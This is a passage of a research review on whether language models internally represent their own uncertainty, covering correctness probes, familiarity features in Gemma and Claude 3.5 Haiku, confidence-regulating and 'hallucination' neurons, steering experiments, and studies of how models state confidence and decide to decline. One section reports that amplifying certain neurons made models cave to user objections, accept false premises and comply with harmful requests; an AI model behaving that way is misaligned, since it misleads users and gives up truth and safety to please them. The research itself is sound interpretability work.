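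An earlier version of the study trained the probe on everything before the line with the final answer. An audit found that 56% of the answers already contained the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been relying on a finished answer. Kirin's new test used only the first 48 tokens of each answer and excluded answers that already contained a conclusion by that point. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities.

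Kirin then repeated the test on 1,164 new and mostly harder questions, and added facts about each question to the baseline, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps it required. This baseline scored 0.681, about the same as the hidden states at 0.683. The two together scored 0.734. The improvement of 0.053 over the baseline had a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it may be due to chance.

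However, difficulty can't explain a difference between two answers to the same question. In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline.

This is good evidence that the probe detects more than difficulty, but less clear evidence of a hidden signal. A classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did just as well, at 75%. The wrong answer also tended to reach its conclusion sooner. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe picked the right answer 76% of the time when the wrong one finished first, but only 52% of the time otherwise. The probe may have been detecting that the model was about to conclude too quickly.

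The result also depends on the model and the task. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of pairs on school mathematics, and in 57% of pairs on the logic questions with another version of Ouro. Both intervals included 50%.

### Familiar subjects and confident errors

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which often has little to do with whether the answer is true. For example, a model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer Chicago because it has learned a strong association between Obama and Chicago. The same association gives the right answer to a question about where he has lived.

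They tested the idea on two open models by sorting the errors into two groups. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If they changed more than the average for correct answers, the error was an associated one, like Chicago for Obama. Otherwise it was unassociated, as when a model makes up a birthplace for someone it has learned almost nothing about. They then measured how well various methods could separate each group from correct answers:

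| Method | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The subject's Wikipedia page views predict unassociated errors almost as well as a probe does. Much of the success of probes on factual questions could therefore come from detecting obscure subjects. For associated errors, page views and token probability are no better than guessing, and the probe is somewhat better but still too weak to rely on.

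The sorting method probably exaggerates the contrast. Cheang and colleagues chose the associated errors because the model produced them in much the same way as correct answers, so one would expect their hidden states to look similar. Llama also made far fewer associated errors (1,406) than unassociated ones (7,381). Even for the most popular subjects, 14% of its answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated.

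Lu (2026) reaches a related conclusion in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* by asking models to judge their own answers. These judgments are usually right, so an ordinary probe could be detecting either the answer's correctness or the model's judgment of it. Lu examined cases where the model was confident but its judgment was wrong. In these cases, probes trained on correctness often scored wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected.

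Lu then estimated separate directions for the model's judgment of its answer and for the answer's actual correctness. In all four models, the judgment direction scored above chance when Lu transferred it from mathematics to factual questions or the reverse. The correctness direction scored below chance in every such test. The signal that carries over between subjects thus seems closer to the model's opinion of its answer than to whether the answer is correct.

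This is a serious problem for using a probe as a truth detector. It matters less to the question of whether models have a signal of their own uncertainty, because an internal estimate of whether an answer is correct is such a signal. But like a person's confidence, it will miss confident errors.

### New datasets

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues failed to generalise in basic ways. For instance, a probe could do well on one set of statements and badly on their negations. Later work has found that how well a probe generalises depends heavily on the training data.

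In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on a single dataset had an AUROC of only 0.39–0.66 on others. Training on several datasets raised this to 0.73–0.91 for assistants with at least a billion parameters. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that directions learned from varied trivia generally transferred better than those from narrow sets such as Olympic medals, and that the narrow sets mostly gave directions nearly at right angles to each other. A probe trained on one kind of question can succeed by using clues found only in those questions, and varied training data makes those clues less useful.

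As with P(IK), calibration transfers less well than ranking. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model on logic puzzles. On AIME problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.81, slightly better than that of a probe trained on AIME itself. But the logic-puzzle probe's calibration error (ECE) was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the AIME probe.

Results for computer code can depend heavily on the setup. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested 576 combinations of model, prompt, token position, training data and method for picking the correct program out of four. Taking the difference between averages was the most dependable method, but the best prompt and token position differed between the two tests.

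They also suspected that probes were using irrelevant differences between programs, such as variable names, so they built pairs of programs that differed only by one small bug. On one test, a probe trained on these pairs told the correct program from the buggy one very accurately, but this accuracy did not carry over to ranking the test's candidate programs.

### Why a successful probe does not show that the model uses the signal

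A probe is a separate program that researchers train on labels the model never had. It shows that a pattern is present in the hidden states, but the model's later layers may not use it.

A probe's output also depends on how researchers train it. Subhnil and colleagues built a second probe on the same layers of the same models, using a different training design that included how often the model recovered from each point. The original probe tended to score solutions ruined at one step higher than recoverable ones (AUROC 0.76), while the second tended to rank them the other way (AUROC 0.40 for the same ordering). Both orderings can be extracted from the hidden states, but this doesn't show which, if either, influences what the model writes.

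One experiment provides evidence that a model makes poor use of this information. Zhang and colleagues stopped a model's reasoning as soon as the probe assigned an intermediate answer a high enough probability of being correct. This saved up to 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. If the model had been using the same information efficiently to decide when to stop, the probe would have saved far fewer tokens.

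The low probe scores before "I don't know" answers are consistent with the signal causing the model to decline, but the obscurity of the questions could equally explain both the low scores and the declining.

### How much do hidden states add to the output?

In their November 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues measured this for three models on two sets of factual questions and one multiple-choice test. They first used the meanings of one answer and 20 further samples, then added token probabilities, and finally added hidden states.

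Over the nine combinations, token probabilities and hidden states together raised the AUROC by between 0.001 and 0.043. The gains were smallest on the multiple-choice test, where the wording can't vary. The results for the base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5-7B on one set of factual questions, TriviaQA, show where hidden states helped:

| Information available | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
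| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.884 | 0.871 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.893 | 0.884 |
| Plus hidden states | 0.897 | 0.908 |

Hidden states added 0.004 for the base model and 0.024 for the assistant. The pattern was the same on PopQA, the other set of factual questions. This fits the evidence that post-training often makes token probabilities less informative. The hidden states may retain some of the information that has become harder to extract from the output. For Llama's assistant, though, the gains were small on both sets.

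Hidden states were most useful for detecting confident errors. When Liang and colleagues kept only answers with high token probabilities, all the classifiers became worse at finding the remaining errors, but on factual questions the classifiers that used hidden states widened their lead over the others. *The Confidence Manifold* found a similar pattern. Its probes were far better than semantic entropy and P(True) on questions about common misconceptions, but no better on ordinary questions.

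These comparisons favour hidden states in one respect, because the classifiers were trained on questions like those in the test, while semantic entropy needs no training. But the survey also understates the usefulness of hidden states, because it measured what they add once 20 sampled answers are available, whereas a probe alone needs only one pass through the model.

Liang and colleagues also divided the last hidden state into a part that strongly affects the model's token scores and a part that barely does. The second part predicted correctness well on its own, but adding it to the first hardly improved the prediction, so most of its information about correctness was also in the first part. Its accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the hidden state contains information about correctness that is missing from the output.

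## Are there particular neurons or features that signal "I do not know this"?

A probe combines thousands of numbers, so its success doesn't show which part of a network produces a signal of likely error. Some researchers have therefore looked for individual neurons or features that they can strengthen or switch off to see whether the model starts or stops declining to answer.

Some of these researchers study neurons. In each layer, the hidden state passes through a block of neurons after attention. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the hidden state. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 10,240 neurons in each of its 34 layers, or 348,160 in all. Other researchers study features, which are directions in the hidden state that many neurons can contribute to.

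A neuron or feature that seems to signal ignorance may respond to how familiar the subject is, how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities, or how likely the answer is to be wrong. These are often correlated, so they are hard to tell apart. But a model can recognise a name and still get a fact about the person wrong, as Mistral 7B did with Dominik Hasek.

### Features for known and unknown names

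Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a long list. Many of these directions correspond to something recognisable, such as a sentiment.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the names in between. They then scored each feature by how often it was active on the last token of a name:

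score = share of unknown names − share of known names

A feature that was active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85 (0.90 − 0.05). For known-name features, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They took each feature's lowest score across the four kinds of name and chose the features for which it was highest, so the same feature had to work for both songs and basketball players. The best features were in the middle layers. The unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-name feature was active on the real versions.

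Next, they tested whether the features affect what the assistant version of the model does. Steering adds a feature's direction d to the hidden state h with a chosen strength α:

h_new = h + αd

In the smaller model, adding the unknown-name direction made the assistant decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the assistant decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals. In one example, the assistant then made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar but weaker results.

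The added directions were about twice as long as the hidden state, and an intervention that strong may produce behaviour that never occurs naturally. In a second test that avoids this problem, Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no part of the network could write in the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The model therefore seems to use this direction when it refuses without intervention.

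The unknown-name direction also interferes with recall. Normally, later attention steps gather facts about a person or film from the last token of the name. Adding the direction reduced this attention, even for known names, so some of the refusals may have happened because the model could no longer retrieve the facts.

These features respond to familiarity more than to the particular question. A model processes text from left to right, so in "The film 12 Angry Men was directed by", the hidden state at the end of the title would be the same if the rest of the sentence were about the film's caterer instead of its director.

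### What happens inside Claude for two names

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how such features lead Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to answer or refuse. The researchers split the model's computation into features with a method related to sparse autoencoders, then mapped which features strengthened or suppressed others as the model produced a single token.

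They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not recognise, and told it to answer in one word. According to their map, this happens:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features. This seems to happen for any question in that format, so declining is the default.
2. The tokens of the name, together with a general feature for first names, activate "unfamiliar name" features. These strengthen the "can't answer" features.
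3. Features related to sport raise the probability of naming a sport.
4. The "can't answer" features have the greater effect, and the reply begins "I apologize".

For Michael Jordan, the path is different:

1. The chat format again favours declining.
2. The name activates features specific to Michael Jordan, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, which end up weak or inactive.
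4. With little left to favour declining, the model answers "Basketball".

When the researchers left out the chat format and had the model continue "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". A base model has to continue the text, and the name of a sport is a sensible guess.

Experiments support much of this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes had to be large compared with the features' natural activity, and the researchers concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

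### A familiar name and a made-up answer

One of the paper's examples of a hallucination involves Karpathy. When asked to name one of his papers, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model said it could not confidently name one.

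The name "Andrej Karpathy" activated several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features, although less strongly than "Michael Jordan" did. This was apparently enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, so instead of refusing, the model named a paper that a deep learning researcher might plausibly have written.

The researchers tested this by suppressing the "known answer" features in the question about Karpathy. The "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough suppression the model declined to answer. In the question about Batson, strengthening the "known answer" features made the model invent a paper.

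The "known answer" label is therefore somewhat misleading, since these features can be active when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the fact. This mechanism may also help explain the errors that Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect, such as answering that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. A circuit like this one would do little to prevent a wrong answer about a subject as familiar as Obama.

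The map comes from a few questions to one model, but both it and the Gemma results indicate that features for familiar and unfamiliar names affect whether an assistant declines to answer.

### Neurons that flatten the next-token probabilities

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) describes two kinds of neurons that mainly change how confident the next-token prediction is, with examples from the small base models GPT-2 Small and Pythia 410M.

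Entropy neurons work through layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size before the model computes its token scores. An entropy neuron adds a large amount to the hidden state in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the scores. Because the hidden state is now larger, normalisation shrinks the parts that do determine the scores. The scores move closer together and the probabilities become more even, much as they do at a higher temperature.

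Token frequency neurons move the prediction towards or away from each token's overall frequency in text. Without information from the context, a model's best prediction is these frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues found that the models' predictions tended to be closer to them when their entropy was higher.

Both kinds of neuron control the spread of the next-token distribution. That spread may reflect only uncertainty about wording, so an active entropy neuron does not necessarily mean that the model lacks a fact.

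### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for neurons that predict false answers in six open models. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured how large its contribution was compared with the output of the whole block of neurons, at the tokens containing the answer:

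contribution of neuron j = ‖output of neuron j‖ / ‖output of all neurons in the layer‖

They then trained a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. These made up 1 to 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

In Gemma 3 27B, H-Neurons identified false answers to trivia questions with 83.6% accuracy, against 65.2% for the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap", their accuracy was 95.9%, against 58.2% for random neurons. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception on these questions, where its H-Neurons scored 43.1%, lower than random neurons.

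These neurons may partly respond to familiarity. Questions that a model always gets wrong tend to be about more obscure subjects than questions it always gets right, and an invented medicine is completely unfamiliar. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, as Kirin did with a probe, would better test whether the neurons signal error.

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text in the prompt, give up correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. On this interpretation, H-Neurons are closer to a tendency to answer anyway than to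 a signal of "I do not know this".

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, and found much weaker effects. In Gemma, nine neurons were enough to detect false trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.811, but switching them off lowered the model's accuracy only from 49.6% to 47.2%. In MedGemma, switching off seven neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%.

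Cavus and colleagues took these small but statistically significant drops in accuracy as confirmation that the neurons affect behaviour. The drops are odd, because one might expect a model to become more accurate without its "hallucination neurons". Their grading counted refusals as wrong, so more refusals could explain the lower accuracy. But doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly in both models, so both changes may simply have disturbed the network. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether the models' general abilities suffered.

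They also found that the method doesn't pick out a unique set of neurons. Of the 22 neurons it selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had activations that closely followed those of neurons it had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, this kind of classifier keeps one more or less arbitrarily and gives the rest a weight of zero. Small changes in the training data often changed the selection, and no neuron was selected for all three sets.

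Yet the classifier, which was trained on trivia, also worked well on biomedical questions, where it detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.868. The information seems to lie in a larger group of related neurons, and each search picks out a few of them.

### Directions that predict errors

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts errors directly. They excluded questions that the assistant version of Gemma 2B declined to answer, then compared features just before its right and wrong answers. The best feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature was active on statements such as one saying that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

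Braun, Loose and colleagues (*U-Space*, October 2026) used newer and larger models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small 1.1). They derived their directions from words that express uncertainty or certainty, without using any right or wrong answers. For each word, they calculated which change to a middle-layer hidden state would tend to raise that word's score later in the computation. They then subtracted the average change for certainty words from the average for uncertainty words to get a direction. They built four of these directions, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

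They measured how strongly the hidden state pointed in these directions when the model finished its reasoning, and multiplied the result by the average entropy of its token predictions during the reasoning. On four tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and other subjects, this combined score had an average AUROC of 0.711. The length of the output alone scored 0.686, because wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning. Braun and colleagues therefore also compared only outputs of similar length, with these AUROCs:

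| Measure | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of output | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
| Average token entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Four uncertainty directions | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Directions and entropy | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

The directions predicted errors about as well as entropy did. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, so the directions contain some information about likely errors that isn't in the average spread of the next-token distribution. But an AUROC of about 0.7 still leaves many errors undetected.

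When Braun and colleagues added the directions to the hidden states, the models' answers became more hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions. The directions can therefore affect what a model writes, although we might expect adding a direction tied to words of doubt to produce such words.

In one of their examples, Qwen3.5 wrote that Shakespeare never specifies whether Hamlet was left-handed, and the direction for missing information was prominent at "specifies". The information is missing from the play, and the model's statement about it may be entirely reliable. The Gemma feature that responds to fires under investigation has the same ambiguity. A direction can represent uncertainty described in the text as well as the model's own uncertainty, and researchers have to separate the two before treating it as a signal of ignorance.

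### Does one job mean one neuron?

Several studies from 2026 challenge the idea that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, which was part of why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, notes that the figure depends on what one counts as a single job and how one treats weak activations.

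*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this with more detailed tests of another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of its neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though some had several. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

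This makes it more reasonable to look for neurons related to ignorance, because such a neuron would probably be interpretable. It doesn't imply that there is only one, since hundreds of neurons can each have the same main job. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. The near-duplicates that Cavus and colleagues found are also consistent with many neurons sharing a job.

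Larger models may have more neurons to check for a signal of not knowing. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

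Neurons that are easy to interpret may not make the best detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their apparent function and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If the same holds for uncertainty, a neuron that clearly responds to missing knowledge could still predict errors less accurately than a trained probe.

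### How close is this to the neuron Karpathy imagined?

In 2025 Karpathy imagined a neuron that activates when a model is uncertain but has no connection to the words "I don't know" until training provides one. The Gemma results support much of this idea. The sparse autoencoders that revealed the unknown-name direction were trained on the base model, and changing that direction also changed whether the assistant refused to answer. This suggests that pre-training produced the signal and post-training connected it to refusal.

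The signal is not a single neuron, however, and the clearest cases are about familiarity. This is close to a cruder rule, declining whenever a name looks unfamiliar, that could also explain why Karpathy's remedy works. Entropy neurons are individual neurons that affect a model's confidence, but they regulate how widely probability is spread over possible next tokens, whatever the reason for the spread.

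Claude 3.5 Haiku also differs from Karpathy's account, in which a model answers by default. In a chat, it refuses by default unless a signal of familiarity suppresses the refusal. The model could already decline to name a paper by Josh Batson, but it invented one for Karpathy because it recognised his name. A stronger connection between uncertainty and "I don't know" might not have helped unless the model also detected that it was missing this particular fact.

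## Does a model use its internal confidence when it reports a number or declines to answer?

The features that respond to unfamiliar names affect whether Gemma and Claude decline to answer, but they mostly reflect whether the model recognises a subject. To avoid errors about familiar subjects, a model would need an internal signal of its confidence in the particular answer. It could report that confidence when asked, and use it to decide whether to answer when it may decline.

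Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind and various colleagues looked for evidence that models use their internal confidence in these ways in three studies from 2026. They studied how a model arrives at a stated confidence, what makes it decline to answer, and whether it can find errors in answers it has already given. Most of their interventions on hidden states used Gemma 3 27B, Google's own mid-sized open model.

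### Is confidence computed only on request?

Suppose a model has answered "Portugal" and a user asks how sure it is. The model might assess the answer only then, by attending back to the question and answer. Or it might retrieve a confidence estimate it formed as it finished the answer.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these two possibilities on trivia questions. They gave Gemma a prompt containing a question, the short answer it had given earlier, a line break, and then instructions to rate the answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). The prompt ended with "Confidence:" and Gemma wrote the rating. Its ratings were moderately good, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

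Gemma's hidden state at the line break can depend on the question and answer, but not on the request for a rating, which comes later. If that hidden state already contains a confidence estimate that affects the rating, the model computed it without being prompted to.

The researchers first tried to steer Gemma's confidence ratings. They averaged the hidden states for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting direction should reflect confidence rather than correctness. Adding this direction to the hidden state at the line break raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon also worked, but mainly at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

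Patching tests whether restoring a single hidden state is enough to bring back confidence that researchers have removed. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about what Gemma was rating, and its confidence fell to the lowest class. They then put back the original hidden state at one position and layer. Doing this at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, but doing it at the next token recovered none.

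The line break might still hold only a description of the answer, which later layers use to work out a confidence. To test this, the researchers swapped the line break's hidden state between questions. When a question with a high confidence rating received the hidden state from one with a low rating, its rating fell, although the prompt text was unchanged. The reverse swap raised low ratings, and swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect. A detailed summary of the other question and its answer might produce the same result, but steering had used one direction for every question, which fits a stored level of confidence better.

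Attention blocking showed how the information travels. For this, the researchers used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9 almost immediately after the answer. They prevented one position from attending to another and counted how often the rating changed:

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | about 10%, same as control | none |
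| Final colon to line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

Confidence information thus seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and then to the colon a few layers later. But each block left most ratings unchanged, so this can't be the only route.

The original, longer prompt has over a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon. In that prompt, blocking the direct connection had no effect, probably because other tokens passed the information on. When the researchers stopped every later token from attending to the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to it, 40% changed. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe retrieval as the dominant mechanism in these settings, but not the only one.

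They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They did not test whether slightly rewording the prompt, or telling the model to sound confident, would change the pattern.

### First-order and second-order confidence

In a 2017 paper on human decisions, Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw distinguished two sources of confidence. First-order confidence comes directly from the process that chose the answer. In a language model that used first-order confidence, a high probability for "Portugal" would produce high stated confidence. Second-order confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the answer, which can use other information and give a different result. Recall and recognition differ in a similar way. Someone trying to remember an actor's name may come up with the wrong one and then recognise that it is wrong.

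Gemma's confidence ratings reflect more than the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of these probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the first token's, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Hidden states at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering at the last token before the answer, where the model computes its first answer token, did not change the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a second-order evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

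The steering result supports this conclusion, but the variance figures are less decisive. All six summaries describe only the tokens Gemma wrote. None measures how it spread the remaining probability among other answers, which is the information that makes semantic entropy useful. Some of the 38% could reflect that spread, and a confidence based on it would still be first-order.

The additional information also does not make the ratings more accurate. The average token probability predicted whether an answer was right slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. The evaluation may include both useful knowledge about the answer and biases, such as a tendency to trust answers that sound typical.

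### Does confidence decide when a model declines?

A model could report its confidence when asked and still ignore it when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult set of factual questions, rewritten as multiple choice. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offers Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The study had four phases:

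1. The models chose among four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling, and separately asked for a confidence in words.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to decline.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's hidden states while it made this choice.
4. They told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, and varied it from 0 to 100%.

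The option to decline became available only after the first phase, so it can't have influenced the confidence from that phase. If that confidence predicts later behaviour, it is more likely to be a cause of declining than a by-product of it.

These are the results of the first two phases:

| Model | Right in phase 1 | Right in phase 2 | Wrong in phase 2 | Declined in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
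| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% |

The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it because it declined only 4% of the questions. That left about 40 cases, hardly enough to analyse what made it decline. The results therefore describe only models that decline fairly often under this prompt. Llama may well have had a similar internal confidence that had little influence on whether it declined.

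In the other four models, lower confidence in phase 1 made declining more likely in phase 2. For GPT-4o, the standardised effect of confidence (the effect of a typical difference in confidence) was 0.99, about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its subject and wording, or how closely Wikipedia articles matched it. Raising confidence by 10 percentage points lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. The models differed in how confident they had to be to answer. Gemma was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 38%, and DeepSeek at about 74%.

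Confidence was the best predictor the researchers tried, but it left much of GPT-4o's behaviour unexplained. On a measure of fit from 0 to 1, confidence alone scored 0.11, and all the predictors together scored 0.14.

Declining to answer based on this confidence reduced GPT-4o's wrong answers from 363 to 134, but it also reduced its right answers from 637 to 300. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse an error is than no answer.

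The prompt strongly encouraged caution by falsely warning that some questions might have no correct option and adding that "it's better to be safe than sorry". The experiment therefore shows what models can do when invited to decline. Karpathy's 2023 claim was about what they do by default, so these results don't directly contradict it.

### Changing the confidence and the threshold

In phase 3, the researchers tried to show that confidence affects whether Gemma declines to answer. They took the difference between its hidden states on questions where it strongly preferred one of the answers to declining and its hidden states on questions where this preference was weak. Gemma normally declined about 28% of the questions. Steering it along this difference towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and steering it towards high confidence lowered the rate to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered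 questions changed much less, from 59.2% with low-confidence steering to 53.7% with high-confidence steering.

The change in behaviour is large, but the direction may not represent confidence alone. The researchers selected the questions partly by how much probability Gemma gave to declining. The direction could therefore include a preference for answering over declining (option 5), regardless of the model's confidence in its answer. Using a direction from phase 1, which had no option to decline, would have been a cleaner test.

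Kumaran and colleagues also estimate that 67% of steering's effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The first figure is hard to interpret because their measure of the shift includes the probability of declining. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so a large enough shift on this measure is almost the same as a change of decision.

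The fourth phase changed the confidence threshold in the instruction and left the hidden states alone. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from phase 1 still mattered at every threshold. The standardised effects were similar, at 1.09 for confidence and 1.03 for the threshold. This is good evidence that the model used both, although it followed the instruction only roughly. When its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or decline at a threshold of about 46%, even though the instruction clearly called for an answer.

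The same prompt had little effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 made it decline more than 80% of the questions at that threshold. Whether Gemma acts on its confidence therefore depends partly on the exact wording of the request, which users can't be expected to optimise.

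### A less accurate signal that still affects behaviour

In all four models, the confidence that the model stated in words also predicted whether it would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the probability of the chosen option. But stated confidence was poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the option probabilities.

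Kumaran and colleagues see this as a sign that second-order evaluation contributes to the decision. If so, it may not always help, because a model that declines partly because of an evaluation barely better than guessing will decline some questions it would have answered correctly.

They also trained probes on Gemma's hidden states just before it chose an answer. A probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and its score did not help predict when Gemma would decline to answer once the two kinds of confidence were known. Gemma therefore didn't seem to be acting on hidden, more accurate knowledge of which answers were wrong. But other information in the same hidden states did predict declining, with an AUROC of 0.77 after accounting for both kinds of confidence. The researchers could not identify this information, but it came from Gemma's processing of the answer options, and neither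 the question's difficulty nor the spread of probability over the options explained it.

### Can a model find its own errors?

Karpathy's example of a model recognising its own mistake was a poem, which the model can check by rereading. Factual errors are harder to catch by rereading. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studied errors of this kind. Gemma answered each of 7,227 trivia questions in a few words, without reasoning. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked what it believed the correct answer was.

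Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so an endorsement gives limited reassurance. A rejection is more informative, since these rates imply that roughly five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong.

The second attempts raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed, and about a third of the new answers in both groups were right. In total, it changed 856 wrong answers and corrected only about 15% of its original errors.

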